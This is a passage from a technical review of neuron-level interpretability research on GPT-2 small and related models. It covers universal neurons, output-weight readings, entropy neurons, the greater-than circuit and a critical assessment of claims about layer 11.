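Some of the missing 20% may have changed very little, since a neuron that slips from 0.51 to 0.49 falls below the cutoff. A persistent neuron might also fire on different text than before, because the measure requires only that it have a close match at both times.

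### Removing universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues also set groups of neurons to zero and measured the change in the model's loss and in its next-token probabilities. For the probabilities, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) · log[Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x)]

where Pₜ(x) is the original probability of token x at position t, Qₜ(x) is its probability after the ablation, and T is the number of positions. The result is 0 if nothing changes.

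Removing all the universal neurons changed the output substantially. When the researchers removed them one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect on both measures. The paper gives effects for whole layers but not the number of universal neurons in each, so this doesn't establish that each universal neuron in the first layer matters more than one in layer 9. The first layer may have more of them, since single-token neurons are concentrated at the start of the model. A change in the first layer also alters the input to all eleven later layers.

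The paper also reports that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, changed the output very little. This claim is harder to accept. Balogh found that zeroing all of layer 11 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small raised perplexity by 16.9%. If non-universal neurons contributed almost nothing, the few universal neurons would have to account for nearly all of that increase. Non-universal neurons also tend to fire more often, so setting them to zero should disturb the model on more tokens.

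One possible explanation is that the researchers removed only a sample of non-universal neurons. They call these "control" neurons when describing the method, which would make sense if the group were the same size as the universal one. But in the results they refer to all non-universal neurons, without explaining the discrepancy. Until someone repeats the experiment and states the group sizes, the original result is poor evidence that the other 94% are unimportant.

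### Neurons below the threshold

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for universality. In the 2025 results, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the number of universal neurons, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the number by more than half.

A monosemantic neuron can also fall below the universality threshold because of the neurons in the other copies. Suppose a neuron in copy a fires only on feature F. In each other copy, the neuron that responds to F responds equally strongly to three other features, and all four features are equally rare. By the formula for neurons with several meanings, the correlation is about 0.5. Subtracting even a small baseline of 0.1 leaves 0.4, so the neuron in copy a doesn't count as universal.

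Conversely, a neuron can count as universal when only one of its several meanings recurs. Suppose neurons in two copies both respond to F with an activation of 6 and to three other rare features with an activation of 2, but those three features differ between the copies. The correlation is 36/48, or 0.75. With similar matches in the remaining copies and a baseline of 0.2, the neuron has an excess correlation of 0.55, which is enough to count as universal.

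Some universal neurons may also be polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to duplicate others in the same model, including 105 that fire at the beginning of a text (probably in GPT-2 medium, the source of most of their examples). But when they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few exact duplicates. They take this as evidence that the neurons either form a group whose separate errors average out or respond to the same common feature but different rare ones. The second explanation would make them polysemantic.

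Retrained copies may also represent the same features without using matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on image models, in which networks learned the same low-dimensional spaces but not the same individual directions within them. The low share of universal neurons is consistent with unrelated features sharing a neuron by accident, but also with superposition that arranges the same features differently in each copy.

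The first version of the paper, from January 2024, took the low share as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. Gurnee and colleagues left that sentence out of the journal version in June. The more cautious wording seems right, since the measure can't distinguish a neuron without a clear meaning from one whose meaning is divided differently among the neurons of another copy.

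Readers can't look up these results for a particular neuron in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 500 of layer 8 in a retrained copy has no special connection to L8 N500 in the released model. Readers therefore can't use neuron numbers to match the universal neurons to the released model's catalogue pages or GPT-4 labels.

Researchers could fill this gap by correlating the released model's neurons with those of the five copies. The models use the same vocabulary, so they can compare activations on a text token by token. A high excess correlation for L11 N2172, for example, would suggest that "able", "up" and "regard" belong together for a reason, such as "to" often coming next. A low one would be harder to interpret, because the copies were trained on OpenWebText instead of OpenAI's own data, which could also change which neurons form.

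## Reading neurons from their output weights

A neuron's weights don't depend on the input text, so researchers can study them in OpenAI's released GPT-2 small without a corpus or retrained copies. The most common method uses only the output weights to estimate which next tokens a neuron makes more or less likely, which top-activating texts show only indirectly.

### From output weights to tokens

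Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives one number for each of the 50,257 tokens, the neuron's direct push on that token's logit per unit of activation:

push on token t = u_t · w_out

Here u_t is the token's column of the unembedding and w_out is the neuron's output weights.

The made-up neuron from earlier has output weights (0.5, 0, −2). Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, that they start out equally likely, and that the neuron has an activation of 1:

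| Token | Unembedding column | Push | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | (0, 1, −0.5) | 1 | 33% | 63% |
| "of" | (0.4, −1, 0.1) | 0 | 33% | 23% |
| "the" | (1, 0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 33% | 14% |

The neuron doesn't change the logit of "of", but "of" still loses probability because the logit of "to" rises so much. Only differences between logit changes affect the probabilities, so researchers usually subtract the average change over the whole vocabulary.

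The final normalisation rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the text. This scales all of a neuron's direct effects on the logits by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the list of tokens a neuron promotes most is more reliable than the size of any single effect. If L11 N2172 makes "to" more likely, "to" should be near the top of its list.

### Keys, values and concepts

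The idea of reading output weights as tokens comes largely from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which describes each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that the layer compares with the residual stream, and its output weights are the value the layer retrieves when the key matches. Researchers still use this description, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

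The 2020 experiments used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. Graduate students read the 25 texts that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in the same word. In later layers, more of the patterns concerned meaning.

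The researchers then checked whether each neuron's key matched its value. They took the text that activated the neuron most and compared its next word with the word that the output weights promoted most. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11, but never exceeded 3.5% of neurons in a layer, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is very strict because it uses one text per neuron and requires an exact match with one word from a vocabulary of about 268,000.

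In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied a looser criterion to GPT-2 small itself. Graduate students looked at the 30 tokens most promoted by each of ten random neurons per layer. They recorded a concept if at least four tokens shared a pattern. One neuron, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi".

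| What the annotators read | Share of top tokens that fitted a concept |
|---|---|
| Output weights of single neurons | 37% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 16% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 46% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer, without common words and punctuation | 12% |

The random vectors are an important control, because people can find four related words in many lists of 30. Real neurons scored more than twice as high, so their output weights contain some readable structure. Still, only 37% of the tokens fitted a concept. The researchers consider this an underestimate, since many tokens are word fragments and the annotators had no context.

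The share of neurons with readable outputs varied between about 20% and 65% across layers, but the study examined only ten neurons per layer. The 80 it examined in layers 4 to 11 are 0.3% of the neurons in those layers. The study is therefore good evidence that some middle and late neurons have readable outputs, but a poor basis for estimating how many.

The researchers also picked ten neurons that promoted words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. They describe ten neurons as 0.01% of the total, which fits GPT-2 medium but not GPT-2 small. The output weights correctly predicted the direction of the change in behaviour, but not when those neurons would activate without intervention.

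### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues calculated how strongly neurons in their retrained copies of GPT-2 medium push each token's logit up or down, and found three common patterns. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a related set of tokens and barely affects the rest. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a related set, such as tokens containing an opening bracket. A partition neuron raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the other, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

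A program can look for these patterns using variance, skew and kurtosis, the last two of which the researchers also used to describe pre-activations. Here they are calculated over the tokens in the vocabulary. Four invented neurons show how the statistics separate the patterns. Each has random pushes with a standard deviation of 1 on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, plus the effect in the table:

| Effect of the invented neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
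|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Adds 10 to 100 tokens (prediction) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 16.7 |
| Subtracts 10 from 100 tokens (suppression) | 1.2 | −1.5 | 16.7 |
| Adds 2 to half the tokens and subtracts 2 from the others (partition) | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

High kurtosis shows that a neuron singles out a few tokens, but those tokens may have nothing in common. A person or another test still has to check whether they are related.

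In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about halfway through the layers, then suppression neurons suddenly became more common near the end. This pattern might have been an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix for its starting token vectors and its unembedding, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

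They don't show this trend for GPT-2 small. If it scales with depth, prediction neurons should become common from about layer 6, and suppression neurons should be most common in layer 11 or the last two layers. An ordinary laptop can check this in minutes, because computing the pushes of all 24,576 neurons in layers 4 to 11 takes just under a trillion multiplications.

The shift towards suppression also qualifies the earlier claim that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. In GPT-2 medium, Geva and colleagues measured the pushes of the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. The average push was 1.3 for tokens that rose to first place and stayed there. It was only 0.1 for tokens that lost first place, so other tokens had overtaken them without much direct suppression. But Geva and colleagues also found strong negative pushes on the leading token in the last two layers.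 The two studies mostly agree about the end of the model but differ in how much they emphasize it.

### Why middle layers are harder to read

A neuron can affect the output directly, through the numbers it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If we ignore the final normalisation, its full effect on a token's logit is

effect = a · (u_t · w_out) + u_t · Δ

where a is the neuron's activation and Δ is the resulting change in everything that later layers add. The output-weight method calculates only the first term. For a neuron in layer 11, Δ is zero because no later layer exists. For a neuron in layer 4, Δ includes the responses of seven more layers, and nothing in the neuron's own weights shows how large they are.

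For example, suppose a middle neuron with output weights (1, 0, 0) has an activation of 2, and the column for "Tokyo" is (0, 3, 0). The neuron's direct effect on the "Tokyo" logit is zero. But it can still affect that logit through a later neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0), no bias and output weights (0, 1, 0). If the later neuron would otherwise receive an input of 0, the middle neuron raises the later neuron's activation to GELU(2), or about 1.95, which raises the "Tokyo" logit by about 5.9. The middle neuron might represent "a city in Japan", but its list of promoted tokens would not show this.

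This may help explain why keys and values agreed only from layer 11 of the 16-layer model, which is proportionally about as deep as layer 7 or 8 of GPT-2 small. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent information in a different space from the final one, in which case the unembedding would be the wrong matrix for reading them. They call their assumption that all layers share one space naive.

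In GPT-2 small, even a readable list of tokens from an early or middle layer can be misleading. The residual stream starts with the current token's vector, and the model uses that same vector in the unembedding. If a middle-layer neuron's output weights resemble the vectors for "coffee", "tea" and "soda", the neuron could be predicting a drink or adding the information that the current word is a drink. The list looks the same in both cases, which could be one reason why annotators found concepts in every layer.

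### Splitting one neuron's weights

A neuron that pushes several unrelated groups of tokens produces a mixed list, in which one group may hide the others. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, present a method called ROTATE that tries to separate the groups. It starts with a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a nearby vector v that singles out a few tokens more sharply. The search minimises

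loss = −λ · log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

K(v) is the kurtosis of v's effects on the vocabulary tokens, minus 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0. The cosine similarity cos(w, v) is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, and λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and similarity to w. Without the cosine term, the search could end at a vector that has high kurtosis but little to do with the neuron.

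The researchers call the result a vocabulary channel. The program then hides the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. It also hides "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and whose unusual vectors would otherwise attract the search.

They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel of a neuron's input weights and wrote texts that did or didn't fit the description. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. For comparison, the researchers also split the weights using features from existing sparse autoencoders:

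| Share of channels that passed | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Better of two sparse-autoencoder methods | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did better than the other methods in every layer, but in Gemma more than half of its channels failed. It finds channels without using any text, but the language model that described them was given each channel's best-matching texts as well as its top tokens, so the scores don't measure how well weights alone can explain a neuron.

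The researchers removed one channel from a neuron's output weights and had the model put the remaining vector into words. The removed channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. When the researchers removed a different channel from the same neuron instead, those tokens appeared 14% to 24% more often. The channels therefore seem to be fairly separate parts of the neuron's output.

The researchers also combined the input-side channels into full descriptions of 150 Llama neurons and compared them with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model rated the new descriptions better in 63% to 69% of comparisons. These texts still activate the neurons fairly strongly, but they rank well below the twenty shown on a typical catalogue page.

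Both test models, like OLMo-7B, have gated neurons, which multiply two numbers, while GPT-2's neurons are ungated. The researchers note that ROTATE also works for ungated neurons, so it could run on GPT-2 small without major changes. How well it would do is uncertain. Gemma, which like GPT-2 uses one matrix for both token vectors and unembedding, scored lower than the other test model.

### Comparing input and output weights

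Another approach compares what a neuron reads with what it writes. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, do this with the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights:

cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) / (|w_in| · |w_out|)

For an ungated neuron, a cosine near 1 means that the neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, which they call enrichment. A cosine near −1 means that it removes what it detects, which they call depletion. A cosine near 0 means that it writes in a direction unrelated to the one it reads. The made-up neuron, with input weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.4) and output weights (0.5, 0, −2), has a cosine of −0.18, so it belongs in this last group by their cutoff of 0.5.

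That cutoff is fairly high for GPT-2 small. Two random vectors of 768 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.3 would count as unrelated even though that is far above chance.

Depletion differs from suppression. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of certain tokens, regardless of what activates it. If it fires when the residual stream already points away from those tokens, it strengthens an existing tendency, so it counts as enrichment.

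Gated neurons have two input vectors, so Gerstner and Schütze divided them into six classes. They applied the scheme to 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote to a direction they also read, and 50% did in layers 7 to 11 of 28. Over 80% of these belonged to one class, conditional enrichment, in which one input vector matches the output and the other controls whether the neuron fires. All 12 models had mostly enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers and tended towards depletion neurons in the last layers.

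GPT-2 has a different pattern. Gurnee and colleagues had already calculated the cosine for retrained copies of GPT-2 small and medium, and for Pythia-160M. Neurons with strongly negative cosines fired very often and were mostly in the first quarter of the model (layers 0 to 2 in GPT-2 small). Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models differ considerably in internal structure from older ones. Their results by layer therefore can't be applied to layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small, though the simpler three-way version of their scheme can.

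### Firing conditions and shared outputs

A neuron's output weights don't show when it fires. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. The researchers think these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from being overconfident. A neuron that suppresses years may therefore fire where a year is plausible, rather than where a year would make no sense, as its weights might suggest.

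Neurons with similar outputs can also fire under very different conditions. Gerstner and Schütze examined six late neurons in OLMo-7B that each mainly promote or suppress a small set of tokens. One promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review". Another promotes "these" when the stream points away from "these" but towards words like "today" and "nowadays", probably because "these days" would fit.

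Adding the input weights helps but doesn't settle the question. In their 2026 paper on the catalogue GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze returned to OLMo's "again" neuron. Its two input vectors were similar, so they expected the two input values to have the same sign and the activation to be mostly positive. Instead, on 67.7% of tokens, the values had one particular combination of opposite signs, which made the activation negative. Neurons in GPT-2 small are ungated and have only one input value each, but the same difficulty remains. The input weights show which directions a neuron responds to, but finding out how often the residual stream contains those directions requires running the model.

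Output weights also can't explain why several neurons affect the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found groups of prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens, such as years. They think the neurons' separate errors average out, which is one of their two explanations for near-duplicate universal neurons. If nine neurons had independent errors of equal size, their average would have one third the error. The other explanation, that each neuron also responds to different rare features, could apply here too.

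These explanations make different predictions about texts where only one neuron in the group fires. If the neurons are noisy copies, those texts should be borderline cases for a year. If each neuron also has rare features of its own, the texts should fall into recognisable groups that have little to do with years.

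## What happens when neurons are changed or removed

Researchers couldn't tell from the weights alone why several neurons promote the same tokens, such as years. They can learn more by changing activations while the model runs and measuring how its output changes. In GPT-2 small, they have done this mostly in layers 10 and 11. The neurons they have explained best either work in groups or change the model's confidence without changing its choice of token.

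### Comparing two years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token is a two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid end years was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of invalid ones.

The researchers used path patching to find which components do this. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy whose start year ended in 01. They inserted one component's output from the second run into the first, but only along a chosen route, such as from an MLP layer directly to the logits. A component that had favoured years above 32 would now favour years above 01, so invalid years would become more likely.

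MLP layers 8 to 11 mattered most. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 pass the start year to them. The table shows how much the model's performance fell when the researchers replaced an MLP layer's direct route to the logits, or its routes through later MLP layers.

| MLP layer | Fall when the direct route is replaced | Fall when the indirect routes are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
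| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 8 therefore acts mostly through later layers, while layers 9 and 10 directly raise the logits of years after the start year. Layer 11 affects the logits only directly, and it favours roughly the first 50 years after the start year. When only this circuit received the original sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the gap between valid and invalid years was still 72.7 points. When the inputs were swapped, the gap fell to −36.6 points.

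The researchers then replaced the direct contribution of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons in turn. Most replacements had almost no effect. The neurons that did matter each raised the logits of some end years and lowered others, but none computed "greater than" alone. No single neuron could, because a neuron's direct contribution to a logit is its activation times a fixed weight. Changing the start year scales these contributions but doesn't change their pattern over end years, so a neuron whose output weights separate years at 32 can't move that boundary to 77.

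Several neurons together can approximate "greater than". Suppose nine neurons have thresholds of 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Each fires only if the start year is at or above its threshold, and when it fires it lowers the logits of all end years up to that threshold. For a start year of 47, four neurons fire, and together they lower the logits of every end year up to 40. The logits for 41 to 47 should also be lowered but aren't, so the boundary is only approximately right. The real neurons are less regular, but Hanna and colleagues found that the summed contributions of the ten most important ones also gave an imperfect version of "greater than", and that including more neurons made it sharper.

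This explains what ten neurons do together on one kind of sentence, but not what any of them does in other texts. The test also misses anything that doesn't depend on the start year. A neuron that made all two-digit numbers more likely would do the same in the 01 run, so replacing its contribution would change nothing.

The circuit accounts for some of the model's mistakes, which is good evidence for it. When a sentence describes something that ended in 17YY and started in "17", GPT-2 small wrongly predicts a later year, and the researchers found that it uses the same circuit. Others have since redone the task with transcoders, which replace the neurons with learned features.

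### Changing confidence without changing the ranking

Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights that barely affect any logit directly. Gurnee and colleagues call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens. They work through the final normalisation, which people usually ignore when they interpret output weights.

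The normalisation subtracts the average of the residual stream x and divides by its standard deviation σ(x). Leaving out some learned constants, the logit of token t is

logit = u_t · (x − x̄) / σ(x)

Suppose a neuron adds a vector that has a dot product of zero with every column u_t of the unembedding. The top of the fraction stays the same for every token. If the addition makes the stream larger, though, σ(x) rises, and every logit shrinks by the same factor. Here is what happens to three tokens when σ(x) doubles:

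| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87% | 2 | 67% |
| B | 2 | 12% | 1 | 24% |
| C | 0 | 2% | 0 | 9% |

The ranking hasn't changed, but the model is much less confident. The neuron needs large output weights to do this. If the vector it adds is at right angles to the stream, that vector must be about 1.7 times as long as the stream to double σ(x). A vector half as long as the stream would raise σ(x) by only 12%. A neuron can also make the model more confident. If the stream already contains a large component in the opposite direction, the neuron cancels part of it and σ(x) falls.

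Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of each kind in a retrained GPT-2 medium, with output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.886). When they fixed the first neuron's activation at increasingly high values, the entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. A retrained GPT-2 small had an even more extreme pair. But fixing an activation at an unusual value doesn't show what a neuron does on ordinary text. The researchers also noticed some cases where raising the first neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

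*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied these neurons in GPT-2 small on ordinary text. About a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. The six entropy neurons the researchers selected in layer 11 write almost exclusively to these directions, whereas a random vector would have only 1.6% of its squared length in the 12 weakest directions.

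They then set each neuron to its average activation on 25,600 tokens and measured how much the loss changed. They repeated this while holding σ(x) at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect. The share of its effect that passes through the normalisation is

share = 1 − direct effect / total effect

For 100 random neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For entropy neurons, the share was around 80% in GPT-2 but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the mechanism is less important in those models.

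L11 N2378 is one of the strongest of the six. The researchers reduced its activation to its average wherever it was higher. This slightly improved predictions that were already right, but greatly increased the loss at some tokens where the model was confidently wrong. The neuron therefore slightly worsens predictions on most tokens but prevents a few very large losses. In one text, the model predicted that "Mes" would continue as "mesotherapy", and N2378 reduced the loss when it didn't.

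In a more controlled test, the researchers repeated each of 100 passages of 100 tokens, so that the model could predict the second half by copying the first. Four entropy neurons (N584, N2123, N2378 and N2910) changed their average activation substantially in the second half. Holding N2378 down to its first-half average cut the entropy by up to 70%, so without the increase in its activation the model would be far more confident that the repetition will continue. Doing the same to N584 or N2123 slightly raised the entropy, which suggests they make the model a little more confident in this setting.

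The researchers also traced part of the cause to induction heads, which are attention heads that detect repeated text and predict its continuation. When they effectively switched off one such head in layer 5, the activation of N2378 fell sharply. Switching off two more brought it close to its level before the repetition began.

N2378 is thus one of the few late neurons in GPT-2 small with a tested explanation of what it does and, at least for repeated text, what makes it fire. A neuron catalogue would have been little help in finding this explanation, because the neuron's top-activating texts might show repetition, but its list of promoted tokens would be close to meaningless.

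Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which change each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. Unlike entropy neurons, they act on the logits directly. When a model's uncertainty about the next token is high, its predictions tend to resemble the overall token frequencies, and these neurons move the predictions towards or away from those frequencies.

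The main example of a token-frequency neuron is neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M. Raising its activation suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings the model's prediction closer to the overall token frequencies. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. They also report token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 small, but their detailed results are for Pythia.

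### Turning attention heads down

A neuron can also change how much a later attention head contributes. A head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, and the shares must add up to 100%. Heads often give most of their attention to a marker at the beginning of the text. In the retrained GPT-2 medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the vector that a typical head copies from this marker was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends almost entirely to the marker contributes very little. If a neuron raises the marker's share from 50% to 90%, the share left for all other tokens drops from 50% to 10%, and the head's output shrinks to roughly a fifth.

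Neuron 3594 in layer 4 of that model does this to a head in layer 5. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution from the head's input, the head attended less to the marker and produced a larger output. They show five more pairs of neurons and heads, whose neurons are in layers 14, 19 and 20 of the model's 24. All these results come from GPT-2 medium. If GPT-2 small has similar neurons in its middle layers, multiplying their output weights by the unembedding wouldn't reveal what they do.

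### An account of the whole of layer 11

Two preprints by Peter Balogh come closest to describing a whole late layer of GPT-2 small. The first, from March 2026, describes L11 N2123 as an "exception handler" that fires when seven usually active neurons don't. The second, *Darkness Visible*, from April 2026, names 27 neurons, including N2123 and those seven, and describes them as a readable program for deciding how the layer treats each token.

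Balogh reports that the other 19 neurons tend to fire when N2123 is strongly active. He sorted all 20 neurons into three groups and measured perplexity after setting each group to zero. Perplexity was 31.79 without any change.

| Group | Neurons | Balogh's description | Share of output size on exception tokens | Perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including N2123 and N2910 | Pushes towards common words like "the" and "in" | 54% | 31.86 (+0.2%) |
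| Differentiators | 10, including N584 and N2378 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments | 23% | 32.20 (+1.3%) |
| Specialists | 5, including N737 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | 31.69 (−0.3%) |
| All three groups | 20 | – | – | 32.44 (+2.1%) |

These 20 neurons are more important than average. They make up 0.65% of the layer but produce a rise of 2.1%, against 16.9% when Balogh removed the whole layer in the March paper. Still, most of the layer's effect must come from elsewhere. He calls the remaining neurons, about 3,040 by his count, opaque and leaves them unexplained, so even if every label were right, his account would cover less than 1% of the layer's neurons.

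The seven usually-on neurons also have labels. N2, for example, is labeled "clausal continuation" and fires on words like "and" and "but", while N2600 is labeled "concrete reference" and fires on dates, names and dollar signs. Balogh doesn't report how zeroing these seven affects perplexity.

### How a layer can lower probabilities and still help

Balogh argues that layer 11 does harm when most of the seven usually-on neurons are firing. The table compares his measurements from the March paper (middle column) and the April paper (last column). The rows correspond only roughly, because in April he also counted a neuron as firing when its activation was below −0.1.

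| Usually-on neurons firing | Rise in perplexity when layer 11 is removed | Layer 11's effect on the average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 43.3% | +0.187 |
| 2 of 7 | 31.6% | +0.045 |
| 4 of 7 | 19.1% | +0.014 |
| 5 of 7 | 17.6% | −0.004 |
| 7 of 7 | 10.1% | −0.020 |

In the last row, layer 11 lowers the average probability of the correct token, but removing the layer still makes perplexity worse. This looks contradictory, but the two measures treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose the layer changes the model's predictions for one easy token and one hard one:

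| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the easy token | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the hard token | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average probability | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Average log probability | −3.51 | −2.41 |
| Perplexity | 33.3 | 11.2 |

The easy token loses much more probability than the hard one gains, so the average probability falls. But perplexity depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, so what matters is the ratio by which each one changes. The hard token becomes ten times as likely, while the easy one loses only a ninth of its probability, so perplexity improves.

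Entropy neurons produce this kind of trade, so we should expect a layer that contains them to lower the probability of many confident predictions. Training also favours this trade, because it minimises the average negative log probability.

Balogh suggests skipping layer 11 on the roughly 40% of tokens where all seven neurons fire, saying this would improve predictions. His results are mixed. Two of them count against skipping the layer. Removing it on these tokens raised perplexity by 10.1% in the March paper, and in the April paper it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. In favour of skipping it, the layer lowered the correct token's average probability and, in the March paper, worsened its rank by an average of 4.9 places.

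### A test of "knowledge neurons"

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that some MLP neurons in BERT store specific facts. They found these "knowledge neurons" with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer. Balogh applied the method to layer 11 of GPT-2 small with 20 factual prompts and selected the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt.

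Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If these neurons stored individual facts, different prompts should have produced different lists. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons on a list were among Balogh's 27, whereas a random list would include about 0.2. He acknowledges that this comparison is generous, because the method selects influential neurons and his 27 are influential almost by definition.

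Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, and it rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh concludes that layer 11 strengthens or weakens answers that attention has already brought into the residual stream, rather than storing the facts itself.

The repeated neurons are good evidence that integrated gradients doesn't pick out fact-specific neurons in this layer. The effect of zeroing them has a more ordinary explanation, because one of the eight, N2910, is an entropy neuron, and removing neurons that limit confidence should often make correct answers more probable. However, an average of 12.7 neurons on each list are outside Balogh's 27, and some of those could be specific to a fact.

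The test doesn't extend to earlier layers either. Balogh cites work in which middle MLP layers promote the correct answer during factual recall, and he attributes the difference to the last layer receiving a nearly finished prediction.

### How well the account of layer 11 holds up

The relationship between N2123 and the seven usually-on neurons seems to be real. In the March paper, Balogh reports that N2123's firing rate falls by 94.3 percentage points as the number of usually-on neurons firing rises from none to seven. Across 1,000 random selections of seven frequently firing neurons and one rare one, the largest range he found was 53.5 points. The pattern was also absent from an untrained copy of the model.

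The larger claim, that the layer contains a readable program, is much weaker. Even the basic firing rates differ between the two papers:

| Threshold for N2123 | March paper | April paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |

The April paper uses the activation's absolute value, so it also counts values between −0.1 and −0.17, the lowest that GELU can produce. This might explain much of the gap at a threshold of 0.1, but it can't explain the gap at 1.0, because no negative activation is that large. Both papers used about 500,000 tokens from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The April figure at 1.0 is identical to the March figure at 0.1, so Balogh may have carried the number over to the wrong threshold. The difference matters because the April paper uses the threshold of 1.0 to decide which tokens are exceptions, then groups the neurons by how often they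 fire on those tokens.

The April paper also gives inconsistent figures for those groups. It reports firing rates of 35% to 88% on exception tokens for the Differentiators, but a later table lists N584 at 8.3%, N2378 at 7.4% and N1602 at 24.4%.

The labels are not reliable either. In March, Balogh called N2 "general punctuation" and N2460 "content words", and warned that nobody had validated these labels independently. By April, N2 was described as a neuron for words that continue a clause, and N2460 was reported to fire on "an", "into" and "per", which are not content words. The new labels come with examples but no independent check.

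Stolfo and colleagues offer a better explanation for some of the named neurons. All four entropy neurons they name are in Balogh's exception groups, although he doesn't cite their paper. He describes the Core as resetting the prediction towards common words, based on the tokens its output weights favour most. But every neuron has most-favoured tokens, even one that barely affects any of them. N2123 and N2910 write almost entirely to directions that the unembedding maps to roughly zero, so "the" and "in" may be at the top of their lists without being important.

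This would also explain why zeroing the Core raises perplexity by only 0.2%, even though it produces 54% of the output size on exception tokens. Balogh's explanation is that the rest of the residual stream already provides the same push. If much of the Core's output never reaches the logits directly, the small increase can be explained without this redundancy.

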